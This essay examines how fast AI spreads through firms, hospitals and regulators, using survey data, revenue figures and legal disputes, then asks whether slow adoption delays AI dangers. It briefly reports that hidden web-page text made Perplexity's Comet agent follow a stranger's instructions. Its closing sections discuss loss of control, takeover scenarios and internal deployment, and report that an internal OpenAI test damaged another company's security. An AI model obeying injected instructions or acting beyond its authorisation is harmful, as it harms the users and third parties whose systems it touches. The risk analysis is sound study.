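In the United States, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms but have about 27% of the jobs, while the 0.9% with 250 or more employees have 56%. Large firms are also more likely to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six Census surveys up to early October and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine.

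Allen thinks firm size explains a considerable share of the gap between the Census Bureau's figure for firms using AI at the end of 2025, 18%, and the Atlanta Federal Reserve's 78%. That looks like an overestimate. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) weighted the Census answers by employment, and the share rose only to 32%. Weighting closes 14 of the 60 points, so the rest must come largely from the questions and the people answering them. The Census Bureau asks about the previous two weeks, and about one respondent in ten doesn't know the answer. The Atlanta survey goes to senior executives, who should know more but may also feel pressure to report that their firm is keeping up.

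Reported AI use depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau's question covered only AI used in "producing goods or services". When the Bureau broadened it to any business function, manufacturers' reported use rose by 7.5 points and more than doubled, although their actual use had presumably changed little. Since 19 October 2026 the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", formerly known as AI, because of an executive order. Reported use fell from 24.6% to 24.2% and then rose to 25.0%, so respondents seem to have understood the new term.

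Ramp's figure leaves out free tools and anything a company doesn't buy through Ramp, and it includes subscriptions that nobody uses. Ramp's customers chose a fairly new payment service, so they are probably quick to buy other software too. McKinsey's respondents are even less typical, since 36% of them work for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

The Census survey is the most useful source for studying fragmentation because firms in every industry answer the same question. Its main weakness is a response rate of about 10%. But most of its questions are about ordinary business conditions, so AI enthusiasts have no special reason to fill it in.

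### Most users don't use it for much

A firm where one person drafts adverts with a chatbot and a firm that has rebuilt its customer service around AI both count as AI users. The Census Bureau therefore asked a longer set of questions, covering 15 business functions, between November 2025 and February 2026 (Grundy and Breaux 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*). Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three functions or fewer. The most common function was sales and marketing, followed by strategy and IT.

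Individuals also use AI lightly. In November 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI for their job, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. AI was in use at 69% of firms, but the executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or just under 4% of a 40-hour week. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three.

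Most firms that use AI have not reorganised around it, much as factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* breaks out the Census answers for North Carolina, which closely match the national ones. Of the firms there that used AI, 63% had changed nothing in their operations to support it, while 16% had introduced new workflows and 16% had trained staff.

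Britain's Office for National Statistics found that the average number of AI technologies per business hardly changed between September 2023 and June 2026. That is a poor measure of how deeply businesses use AI, since a chatbot used for ten more tasks still counts as one technology. Most of the other figures date from the winter of 2025–26. An AI company's records contain better signs that use has deepened since 2025.

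### Inside the organisations that pay for ChatGPT

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that employers buy and manage centrally. Three of the five researchers work for OpenAI, which sells it, and the other two were paid contractors. OpenAI has an interest in showing rapid growth, but no survey could match the detail of its records. The researchers used anonymised data on organisations that joined between January 2024 and March 2026, and software rather than people sorted the messages by task.

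One measure of AI use is output tokens, the fragments of text that a model writes. Output rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among organisations that had joined by June 2025. If total output in June 2025 is 1, it grew by 6, and those organisations account for about 3 of that, or about half of the growth.

Organisations that had joined at quite different times all began using tokens faster in early 2026. If the growth came only from firms slowly learning what to do with AI, the early joiners should have sped up first. A common cause is more likely. Better models are the obvious candidate, although longer answers would also raise the token count without anyone doing more work.

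The researchers also matched accounts to listed American companies. Those with ChatGPT Enterprise had a median of 2,934 employees, against 424 for the rest. Companies that had spent more per employee on research in earlier years were more likely to adopt it. There is some evidence of the same pattern for past spending on sales and administration, a rough measure of how well a company is organised. Some companies without ChatGPT Enterprise doubtless use a competitor's AI, which makes the comparison less clear. Among companies that had the product, bigger ones used it less per employee.

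The researchers examined who used ChatGPT at 1,764 organisations six months after each had joined. At the average organisation, managers and directors made up 24% of weekly users, and engineers and other technical staff 11%. The study doesn't report what share of each group uses ChatGPT, because the researchers didn't know how many people each organisation employed in each role. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm, and executives sent fewer. More than half of users wrote documentation or technical text in a given week, and nearly half did technical computer work.

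People in finance asked more about tax and people in retail asked more about marketing, but workers in every industry mostly used AI to write, communicate and work with software. People can do these tasks at a desk without asking anybody outside the firm. The study didn't measure what the workers produced or whether their employers changed any routines, so it can't show whether finishing documents faster sped up any later work.

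### Revenue has beaten the forecasts

AI companies' revenue suggests faster adoption than the surveys do. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count the two had reached $100 billion by July. The superforecasters and the general public were furthest off. AI experts came closer but also expected too little. The heads of AI companies were the only group that was too optimistic, and only slightly.

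Todd scored forecasts of both AI's abilities and its sales, and only the sales bear on adoption. Still, anyone who predicted in early 2025 that slow institutions would hold back spending on AI would have done badly.

AI revenue can be high even if use is shallow, because a small number of customers can spend a great deal. A hundred billion dollars is only about a third of one per cent of American GDP, and the customers are spread around the world. Allen suggests that a few areas, such as software engineering, might generate enough use to justify the investment in AI. If so, revenue mainly reflects how fast AI spreads in the areas where it meets the least resistance.

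Individuals have adopted AI faster than firms. Across the OECD, 37% of people used generative AI in 2025, including 68% of those aged 16 to 24 and 14% of those aged 55 to 74. Older adults can use a free chatbot without any organisation's approval, but 43% of them saw no need for generative AI.

### Work that one firm can hand over, and work that it can't

If fragmentation holds AI back, AI should spread fastest in work where one person or firm can adopt it alone, and slowest where several organisations have to act together. Programming is close to the first case and hospital care to the second, so comparing them is a good test.

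A programmer can install an AI assistant in an afternoon without any customer or supplier having to agree. Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, found in its 2025 developer survey that 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, and that about half of the professionals used them daily. That daily share is roughly four times the share of all American workers who used generative AI daily later that year. The site's visitors may be keener on AI than other programmers, and the figure has very likely risen since.

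This fits the fragmentation account, but programming also suits AI for other reasons. Programmers can run the code to see whether it works, which makes an unreliable assistant much less dangerous, and the companies that build AI write a lot of software themselves. Even in programming, the gains can be limited to the task itself. In *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026), published on the news site Axios, workplace consultant Brian Elliott said that AI had made writing code faster but had not sped up deciding what to do with it.

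The share of health care and social assistance businesses using AI, the simplest measure of adoption, was 25.3% in the Census survey to 1 November 2026. That is almost exactly the national rate, though health care might be expected to lag far behind. The category includes doctors' offices, care homes and child care as well as hospitals, and care homes use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care. Hospitals were early users of one kind of AI, software that predicts things like a patient's risk of getting worse. ONC found that 71% of hospitals had it in their record systems in 2024, usually from the vendor that supplied the record system.

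A hospital or practice can adopt any of these tools by itself. The vendor that controls record sharing also sells the AI, so it has every reason to give the AI access. An AI that follows a patient between hospitals would still need those hospitals to share their records, and the usage figures don't show how many such systems exist. Approval, integration and training all slow medical AI, but only approval always depends on another organisation, so fragmentation probably accounts for well under the three to five extra years estimated in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

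Estate agency has a similar split. In the British survey, 45% of real estate businesses used AI, the second-highest share of any sector (Ingham, 2026, *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*). An agent can write a property description with AI without consulting anyone, but the sale still needs a lender, a surveyor and two sets of lawyers, so writing the description faster won't make the sale go through sooner.

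American firms are least likely to use AI in distribution, production and sourcing. A simpler explanation than fragmentation is that today's AI is better at paperwork than at handling goods. Distribution and sourcing involve dealing with other firms, but production happens inside the firm, and AI use is low there too.

The clearest sign of fragmentation comes from banks. An AI agent that shops on a customer's behalf involves the customer, the bank, the shop and the company that made the agent. If it buys something the customer didn't want, somebody has to take the loss. Rob Hornby, who helps run the consulting firm AlixPartners, told Peck that companies which think they "might be liable further down the chain" are stopping such activity. This is one consultant's impression, and AlixPartners is getting a lot of business from firms unsure what to do with AI. But one would expect banks to hold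 back, because they would bear a risk they don't control.

As with the electrified factories, comparing new firms with old ones can help show whether old routines or outside partners are the obstacle. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms use AI more, which suggests that the obstacle is reorganising the firm itself. The evidence isn't strong, because young firms may cluster in industries like software, and because "using AI" mostly means uses that need no outside partner.

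### The reasons firms give

The Census Bureau asked firms that did not plan to use AI in the next six months why not, and let them give more than one reason. The table sorts the North Carolina answers by cause and adds evidence from other sources where the survey has none.

| Cause | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Lack of need | 63% called AI "not applicable" to their business |
| Skills and reorganisation inside the firm | 22% lacked knowledge of AI and 6% lacked skilled staff |
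| Reliability and security | 22% worried about privacy or security, and 13% thought the technology immature |
| Cost | 7% found it too expensive |
| Regulation | The OECD reports uncertainty about legal and data-protection rules but gives no share |
| Fragmentation between organisations | Banks fear liability for an agent's mistakes, but nobody has measured how many hold back for this reason |

Lack of need keeps far more firms from planning to use AI than cost does. In North Carolina, 56% of all firms had no plans to use it. That group included the roughly 36% of all firms that called AI not applicable and the roughly 4% put off by cost. Some of the 36% are probably wrong about their own business, because many admitted to knowing little about AI, and firms that don't know what a technology can do tend to think it irrelevant.

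Cost seems to matter more to small firms elsewhere, or at least to the groups that represent them. Business Quarter's *British businesses report productivity gains from AI* (2026) describes a call by the British Chambers of Commerce for more government help with smaller firms' financial, technical and workforce barriers, though a business lobby would probably ask for that in any year. The OECD also lists finance and skills among the barriers for smaller firms, along with the difficulty of connecting AI to existing systems. That difficulty could be internal to the firm or a result of fragmentation, depending on who owns the systems.

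Firms that have already bought AI complain about problems inside their own organizations, which would remain even if every outside partner agreed to cooperate. At a dinner that Peck attended, a personnel executive described inheriting a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the money had achieved, and others thought whole workflows might need redesigning. In its filing to go public, Anthropic named "the natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to its growth. The executives in the PYMNTS survey mentioned earlier blamed their own approval processes and unclear ownership.

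Fragmentation does little to explain why some firms have not started using AI. Even if every North Carolina firm that mentioned privacy, security or immature technology was waiting for another organisation, and no firm mentioned more than one of these, they would make up about 20% of all firms. The true share is probably a few per cent. The evidence suggests that depth of use depends more on reorganisation inside the firm, and that better models also drive growth.

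These data can't show whether fragmentation slows AI adoption in work that several organisations must do together. A bank that abandoned a shopping agent because of its lawyers can be counted as a non-user, just like a plumber who has never thought about AI, or it may be counted as a user because its staff write e-mails with a chatbot. A survey could identify such abandoned projects by asking firms that already use AI which projects they had dropped and whether anyone outside the firm had obstructed them.

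## Can AI get past the barriers that stopped earlier technologies?

AI has already got past most gatekeepers in office work because people can use it without anyone else's consent. Elsewhere, a shop, a hospital or a regulator still has to agree. AI offers some new ways to proceed without that agreement, but they fail when the other organisation has to do something itself or when the law requires its permission.

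The table applies the first five conditions of the checklist to four uses of AI. Each "yes" is a reason to expect delay. The sixth condition, whether negotiators can commit their organisations, is hard to judge from outside.

| | Writing and coding at a desk | Shopping for a customer | Renewing prescriptions without a doctor | Following a patient between hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does adopting alone bring little benefit? | No | No, if the AI can use ordinary websites | No | Yes |
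| Does a likely loser control something essential? | No | Yes, the large shops | Partly, because doctors influence the rules | Yes, some hospitals and record vendors |
| Do users lack a bypass? | No | Partly | Yes, if they obey the law | Mostly |
| Is nobody paying for the joint part? | Nothing is joint | Unsettled | Nothing is joint | Unsettled |
| Must the parties agree on a great deal? | No | No, mainly on identity and fees | No, one state can decide | Yes |

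AI has spread fastest in desk work, which meets none of the conditions. Care across several hospitals looks much like record sharing did. The two uses in between each face one or two serious obstacles, which companies and governments are now arguing over.

### People who don't ask

A worker can open a chatbot in a browser and paste in a document without telling anyone. In 2025 researchers at MIT's Project NANDA reported that about 40% of the companies they surveyed had bought a subscription to a language model, while workers at more than 90% regularly used personal AI accounts for their jobs. The 153 survey responses were collected at industry conferences, so the size of the gap isn't reliable, but many workers were clearly using AI without waiting for their employers to provide it.

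This only works with data people can copy. An insurance clerk can have a chatbot draft a letter, but the chatbot can't look up the customer's file or pay the claim until somebody connects it to the insurer's systems.

### Agents that use software built for people

Companies used to need a special connection, such as the APIs in Open Gateway, to make their software work together. An AI agent can instead use the same screens as a person, so the website's owner doesn't have to build anything. The agent takes a screenshot, and a model works out the next step, such as clicking a button at a certain position. The agent takes that step and repeats the process until the task is finished.

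Firms have automated clicks for decades, but older scripts broke whenever a button moved. An AI model can look for the button in its new place. OSWorld tests how well models use ordinary computer programs. People complete about 72% of its 369 tasks. Anthropic's best model completed 14.9% in October 2024 and 61.4% in September 2025, and by early 2026 the leading models matched people.

An AI agent must be more reliable at each step to finish long tasks than short ones. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the agent never notices its own mistakes. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, it finishes 67% of the tasks. At 99.5% per step, it finishes 90%.

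An agent that uses a person's screen has only that person's permissions. For example, a doctor's agent could fetch a record from another hospital's website only if that hospital had given the doctor a login, which is a form of consent.

### Cheaper connections

AI also makes proper connections between computer systems cheaper to build. Matching two hospitals' labels for the same blood test used to require a programmer and a table of codes, but a language model can usually do it from context. In a 2024 study in the journal NEJM AI, a system called FHIR-GPT converted free-text notes about medicines into FHIR, a standard format for health data, and exactly matched the correct answer more than 90% of the time. The rest still needs checking, which is important for prescriptions.

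Old software is another cost. Morgan Stanley, an American bank, built a tool that describes old programs in plain English so that programmers can rewrite them. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that the tool had processed nine million lines of code since January and, by the bank's estimate, saved 280,000 hours of work.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, reduces the number of connections that must be built between AI applications and other systems. The owner of a system, such as a customer database, runs a small program called a server. When an AI application connects, the server sends it a list of available actions, describing each one and the information it requires. The model picks an action, and the server carries it out and returns the result. Connecting 20 AI applications to 50 systems takes 20 + 50 = 70 pieces of software with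 a common protocol, compared with 20 × 50 = 1,000 without one.

OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025 and Google followed, although both compete with Anthropic. In December 2025, when there were more than 10,000 public servers, Anthropic handed the protocol to a foundation within the Linux Foundation, which looks after open-source projects. RCS took 16 years to gain similar support across iPhones and Android phones. MCP spread faster partly because Anthropic committed to a design before anyone negotiated, and partly because a server is useful even if only one AI application connects to it. The number of servers is weak evidence of how much people use them, though, and each owner still decides whether to run one and what it allows.

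### New firms

Someone who can't get an established firm to reorganise can start a new one. In May 2025 the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales authorised Garfield.Law, which uses AI to help small businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 and charges as little as £2 for a letter. Its founders didn't have to change an existing law firm's routines, but they still needed a licence. Named solicitors remain answerable for the AI's work, and the system does not suggest case law, which language models sometimes invent. A new firm also can't control how quickly the courts hear a disputed claim.

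### Amazon and the shopping agents

In 2025 the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an agent that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon had already told Perplexity not to use its AI products in the store. In a letter that October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of concealing what the agent was doing, and in November it sued. The dispute centred on the user-agent string, a short piece of text that a browser sends to identify itself to a website. Perplexity chose not to identify the agent in this text, which made the agent harder for Amazon to block.

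In March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of customers' Amazon accounts. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), stays during the appeal kept the order from taking effect, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court threw it out in August.

Amazon had relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that punishes intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned that the agent is a tool and that the shopper gains access. Comet runs on the shopper's computer and sends pictures of the screen to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon's servers. Smith also warned that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges, and found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. The court left the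 ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The decision is narrow and applies to agents that run on a shopper's own machine, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. An agent that browses from its maker's servers, as OpenAI's Operator did in 2025, might fare worse. Smith expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

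Amazon then turned to its terms of service. On 20 September it blocked Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta, and the next day it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Both moves rest on contract law, according to Ana Maria Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Amazon also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, which could matter because the ruling covers only the facts that were before the judges. Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents too, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

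Amazon has a reasonable case. It compares shopping agents to food-delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, although Meta says the assistant can't see passwords. The security concern has some basis. In August 2025, researchers at Brave, a rival browser company, showed that hidden text on a web page could make Comet's agent follow a stranger's instructions.

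But Amazon also has something to lose. Agents skip the personalised pages it shows shoppers, and it has its own shopping agents. One of them, Buy for Me, drew complaints in January 2026 from small shops that had never agreed to take part.

Other shops have more to gain than Amazon from letting agents in, since agents may bring them customers who would otherwise have gone to Amazon. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published an open protocol for agents' purchases in September 2025, and Google announced another in January 2026 with Walmart, Target and others. Having two protocols could make shops wait before adopting either, as rival 56K modem designs made customers wait, but supporting both costs a shop less than running two sets of modems cost an internet provider. Amazon can therefore probably slow shopping agents but not stop them. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon's fight with Meta*, also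 raises the question of whether shoppers want agents at all.

### Record vendors

A doctor is less free than a shopper to use an AI agent. The hospital usually owns the computer, and its contract with the medical records vendor affects what can connect to the records system.

The health-record vendor Epic is opening its system in stages. By September 2026, ChatGPT for Healthcare, OpenAI's product for hospitals, had an Epic integration, and technology chiefs at five health systems had set a condition for trusting it (Bruce, 2026, *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration*). In October, Epic introduced Connectors, which let its own AI agents find information and carry out tasks in other companies' apps (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). It plans to support both incoming and outgoing agent connections in 2027. Developers and policy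 experts have pressed the company on which tasks outside software will be able to do, who will control access, and who will pay as traffic grows (Deans, 2026, *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*).

Those questions matter because Epic competes with the companies that want to connect. In August 2026 Ochsner Health in Louisiana became the first health system to use Epic's new AI tool for outpatient visits (Hughes 2026: *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool*). Epic could favour its own tools by charging more for outside ones or restricting what they can do. Hospitals still have a choice, and leaders at three health systems have described where other companies' tools remain better (Bruce 2026: *What Epic still can't replace*).

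A common protocol such as MCP may help indirectly. If connecting becomes easy, a vendor that refuses to connect will find it harder to blame poor software.

Patients can also give an AI their own records. Since January 2026, some ChatGPT users in the United States have been able to link their medical records to it. A patient can then get a blood test explained without going through the vendor, but the patient's next doctor doesn't automatically see the records or the explanation.

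### Licences and liability

The law reserves some work for licensed people, however good the software is. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy. By contrast, in January 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews some prescriptions for long-term conditions without a doctor. Separate state laws can speed up a first trial, because a company needs permission from only one state, but they slow national use.

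Firms also have to find out which rules apply to them. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites collections of more than 200 American state and federal AI laws and more than 1,400 standards, and reports that firms don't know which to follow. Google's charitable arm paid for the report, and Google would benefit from simpler rules. Most of the standards are voluntary, so the count probably exaggerates the burden on any one firm.

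Liability can stop a use that the law permits. Balonis (2026), in *Clinical AI's Liability Question Is Really an Access Question*, argues that the American Medical Association's framework for AI shifts liability to health systems. Balonis works for a data-security company that benefits if hospitals worry about this. But a hospital that expects to pay for an AI's mistakes has good reason to check each tool carefully, as the banks wary of shopping agents do.

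Companies can shift this risk by contract more easily than they can change a licensing law. Card networks already have common rules for dividing the cost of fraud between banks and shops, and in 2025 both Visa and Mastercard launched programmes for payments by AI agents. A company confident in its AI could also promise to pay for the AI's errors. If companies won't do this, that is some evidence that the technology is immature.

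### Data that nobody has put together

Sarah Constantin, a writer who worked at the software company Palantir in 2016 and 2017, argued in 2024 that permission and a good model aren't enough if the data is on paper or in machines that don't communicate. To use AI on a manufacturer's data, somebody has to get hold of it, digitise whatever is on paper, put it into a standard form, and build a system to store it. Constantin described a big aerospace firm that reportedly kept its quality tests as scans of handwritten forms, and chip factories where the team running one machine may not be able to see data from the next machine.

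Getting access to the data was often harder than selling the software. One company made potential suppliers spend more than $1 million on a secure room before it would sign a contract. Some employees feared that the software would replace them or make their work look bad. Palantir dealt with this by sending many people to its customers' offices, who won over executives and front-line staff and outmanoeuvred middle managers.

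AI has since made the second and third steps much easier. Constantin found that using commercial chatbots was slower than cleaning the data by hand, but today's models can read scanned handwriting and write and test their own cleaning programs. They still can't tell from a table alone whether two identical columns are copies of one sensor's readings or readings from two sensors that happened to agree that day, so somebody has to ask an engineer.

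The first step has changed much less. In 2025 OpenAI built up a team of engineers who, like Palantir's, work directly with customers, which suggests that Constantin's diagnosis still holds. But most of this obstruction happens inside a single firm, so it is more a problem of reorganisation than of institutional fragmentation. It becomes a fragmentation problem when the data belongs to suppliers or customers.

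Constantin's argument is weaker for new firms. A factory built today can store all its data in one format from the first day, and an AI that does research could learn a lot from published papers without asking any company for its records. It would still need a laboratory to test its ideas, but it could have its own.

### Four sectors that AI might not change

The economist Eli Dourado argued in early 2023 that AI would do little for growth unless governments removed obstacles in housing, energy, transport and health. Computers, the internet and smartphones had not fixed these industries, because their worst bottlenecks were rules and institutions. AI would transform writing, pictures and video, but media makes up only about 2% of the world economy.

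Transport has changed the most since then. Waymo's driverless taxis were giving about 250,000 paid rides a week by April 2025, five times as many as a year earlier. The company needed regulators' permission, and got it in California and several other states. But in February 2026, New York's governor dropped a plan to allow such services outside New York City. Dourado's point about American transport mainly concerned infrastructure, and driverless taxis don't make roads or railways easier to build.

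In housing, California announced in April 2025 that Los Angeles would get AI software to check building plans against the rules before applicants submitted them, to speed up rebuilding after that January's fires. The software can catch mistakes that would send an application back, but it can't change the rules or overcome neighbours' opposition. In energy, AI's most visible effect so far has been to increase demand for electricity.

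Drug development shows most clearly which parts of a process AI can shorten. Insilico Medicine used AI to find a target for a lung disease and design a drug for it, and chose a molecule in 2021 after about 18 months. In June 2025 Nature Medicine published results from a 71-patient trial of the drug, but the larger trials that regulators normally require were still to come. Dourado blamed the industry's dysfunction for the rising cost of trials, which one estimate put at up to $500,000 per patient. Institutions don't cause all of the delay, because even a single owner of every hospital and regulator would have to wait to see whether patients got better.

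Bigger gains from AI could also lead governments to change the rules. A government may tolerate slow permits when they reduce growth slightly each year, but tolerate them less if it sees a neighbouring country growing much faster. Waymo's progress from state to state partly fits this. Dourado could reply that most cities have kept their housing rules even though people have known for decades how much those rules cost.

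### A claim that takes ten days

Suppose an insurer takes ten days to pay a claim for a damaged car, with four days spent working on it and six waiting for other organisations. If AI did all the insurer's work instantly, the claim would still take six days, so the process would be only 10/6 = 1.67 times faster. A better model would not help, because the insurer would have no work left to speed up.

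The insurer gains much more than the driver does, because it no longer pays anyone to work on the claim and can handle far more claims with the same staff. AI could therefore be very profitable in insurance even if drivers notice only a modest improvement.

Now suppose the other organisations use agents too. Three of the six days are spent waiting for the other driver's insurer to accept the blame, two for a garage to send an estimate, and one for the bank's payment to arrive. If the other insurer was slow because of a backlog, its agent can answer in minutes. A mechanic still needs half a day to look at the car, but the garage's agent can then write the estimate at once. The payment still takes a day unless the banks change the system they share. The claim then takes a day and a half, almost seven times as fast as before.

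But the other insurer may have been slow because it preferred to keep the money, or because its rules require a manager's signature. In either case, its agent would not shorten that delay, and the claim would take four and a half days, which is 2.2 times faster than before.

Agents could help with reluctance by making bargaining cheap. Spulber's argument that organisations will reach a deal assumes that negotiating costs nothing, but it is expensive when lawyers do it. Two insurers' agents could settle thousands of small disputes that aren't worth a lawyer's time, if the insurers gave them the authority.

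Agents could also make the waiting longer. Suppose a council's planning desk can deal with ten applications a day, and an average of eight arrive each day at random times. In the standard model of a queue, the average time from arrival to answer is 1/(10 − 8), or half a day. If AI makes applications easier to write and the number arriving rises by less than a fifth, to 9.5 a day, the average time quadruples to 1/(10 − 9.5), or two days.

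Some gatekeepers already face this problem. A British service called Objector began using AI in 2025 to write people's objections to planning applications, for £45. In January 2026 the developers of curl, a widely used free program, decided to stop paying for reports of security flaws because worthless AI-written reports had swamped them. A planning office with the same problem could use AI to sort applications, but the council would have to decide to adopt it.

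## Does AI have to spread widely before it becomes dangerous?

AI has to spread widely before it can cause some of the harms people fear, such as mass unemployment, but not others, such as a cyberattack. A developer can lose control of a model that nobody outside the company has used. Hospitals and town councils that are slow to adopt new technology also tend to be slow to defend themselves, which may make an attack worse.

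### The case that slow adoption buys time

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the best-known argument that AI's effects will arrive gradually. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep under control, and they expect people and organisations to set the pace at which it changes society. The word doesn't mean minor, since they also call electricity and the internet normal technologies. They describe this view as their median forecast and attach no probabilities to it.

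"AI as Normal Technology" describes four stages through which AI passes. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies build it into products. People and firms then decide whether to use the products, and finally organisations change their routines and governments change their laws to suit them. Each stage has its own obstacles, so the full effects of a breakthrough may take decades. For example, GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% on the American bar exam, but practising law involves different work from answering exam questions.

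The later stages also hold back the earlier ones, because developers need to see how products fail in real use. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, compares two systems that learn by practice. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, needed three hours of training to surpass every human player. Driverless cars have taken about two decades, because engineers had to test each improvement on real roads, where a mistake could kill someone. Narayanan and Kapoor think most important work is more like driving than chess.

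Narayanan and Kapoor expect harm from AI to spread as slowly as its adoption. A model can't wrongly refuse anyone a loan until a bank buys it, connects it to its records and acts on its advice, and the bank or its regulator can intervene at each point. Organisations will also try AI on minor decisions before trusting it with major ones, so a system that misunderstands instructions should fail early, when little is at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more and more people's jobs will consist of telling AI what to do and checking that it has done it.

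An economic model in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) offers some support for slow adoption. A technology may start out harmful and become safe as people write rules or invent protections, and in the model this can become harder as use grows. Suppose the chance of making it safe is 20% a year while few people use it and 10% a year once it is everywhere. The chance of success within five years is then 67% at small scale and 41% at large scale. Slow adoption therefore gives extra protection against harms that come from widespread use, but much less against a harm that a single user can cause.

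### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said since

After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, some of them became more sympathetic to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on AI as normal technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor called this reaction strange, because they had never predicted that AI would stop improving. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if it learns to improve itself, because the main obstacles lie outside the AI and a better design can't remove them.

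The guide also separates two arguments that readers had treated as one. The economic argument is that better AI won't overcome the barriers to adoption. The safety argument is that people can control AI without first solving alignment, the problem of giving it goals that match their own. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that someone can believe one and reject the other, but they still hold that benefits and risks "are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed".

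In their November 2026 statement with Rishi Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues take self-improving AI more seriously. Their new research organisation, STABL, will test how close AI is to doing research on itself. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and regard alignment as only one of several defences. They don't recommend fragmentation as a safety measure. They write that slowing change can provide time, but that people who defend existing institutions for their own sake also block improvements, such as driverless cars that are safer than human drivers.

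### The boldest adopters

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over its own development, published the fullest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor in the summer of 2025. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that they looked at the most cautious organisations, while the boldest ones will determine how quickly AI is adopted. Few hospitals had good software for predicting sepsis, but one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, largely without involving their hospitals.

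That figure is weak evidence of how deeply people use AI. The group has a stronger argument about who needs to adopt it: in its scenario, the adopters that matter most are the AI companies themselves, the government and the military. An AI company can use its newest model the day it is ready, without any hospital or bank agreeing to it. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left the military out of their essay because so much about its use of AI is secret.

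The two groups also disagree about how capable AI can become. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think luck limits everyone at such tasks, and that few tasks are like chess, where a computer can far surpass us. The AI Futures Project replied that there is no reason for the limit to lie at the human level. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic's AI found in 2026, suggests that more tasks are like chess than Narayanan and Kapoor thought, though a proof, unlike an election, has clear rules.

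According to *Lab vs. Life*, the essay's argument depends on AI not quickly becoming capable enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies, and on people choosing to keep supervising it even when that costs them money. If that prediction is wrong or people stop supervising AI, the slow pace of ordinary adopters offers much less protection.

### How many organisations each danger needs

*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) sorts bad outcomes into catastrophic misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power among a few people. The table adds three dangers that would probably develop more slowly.

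| Danger | Who has to use AI first | Would slow adoption elsewhere delay it? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer loses control of a model | The developer | No, unless slow sales leave it short of money |
| Cyberattack | One person or group with access to a capable model | No, and slow defenders would suffer more damage |
| Biological attack | One person or group with access, materials and skill | No, although the physical work takes time |
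| A few people seize power | One company, government or army | Only if it makes rivals or opponents harder to control |
| Mass unemployment | A great many employers | Yes |
| Breakdown of critical services that rely on AI | Many hospitals, utilities or banks | Yes |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Most large organisations | Mostly yes |

Employers that adopt AI slowly do not delay the first three dangers. But a danger isn't likely just because it needs few adopters. Biological attacks and seizures of power face other obstacles.

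### One company is enough

**Internal deployment** is an AI developer's use of its own models inside the company, including models it hasn't released. In July 2026, an internal test at OpenAI damaged another company's security with no customer involved.

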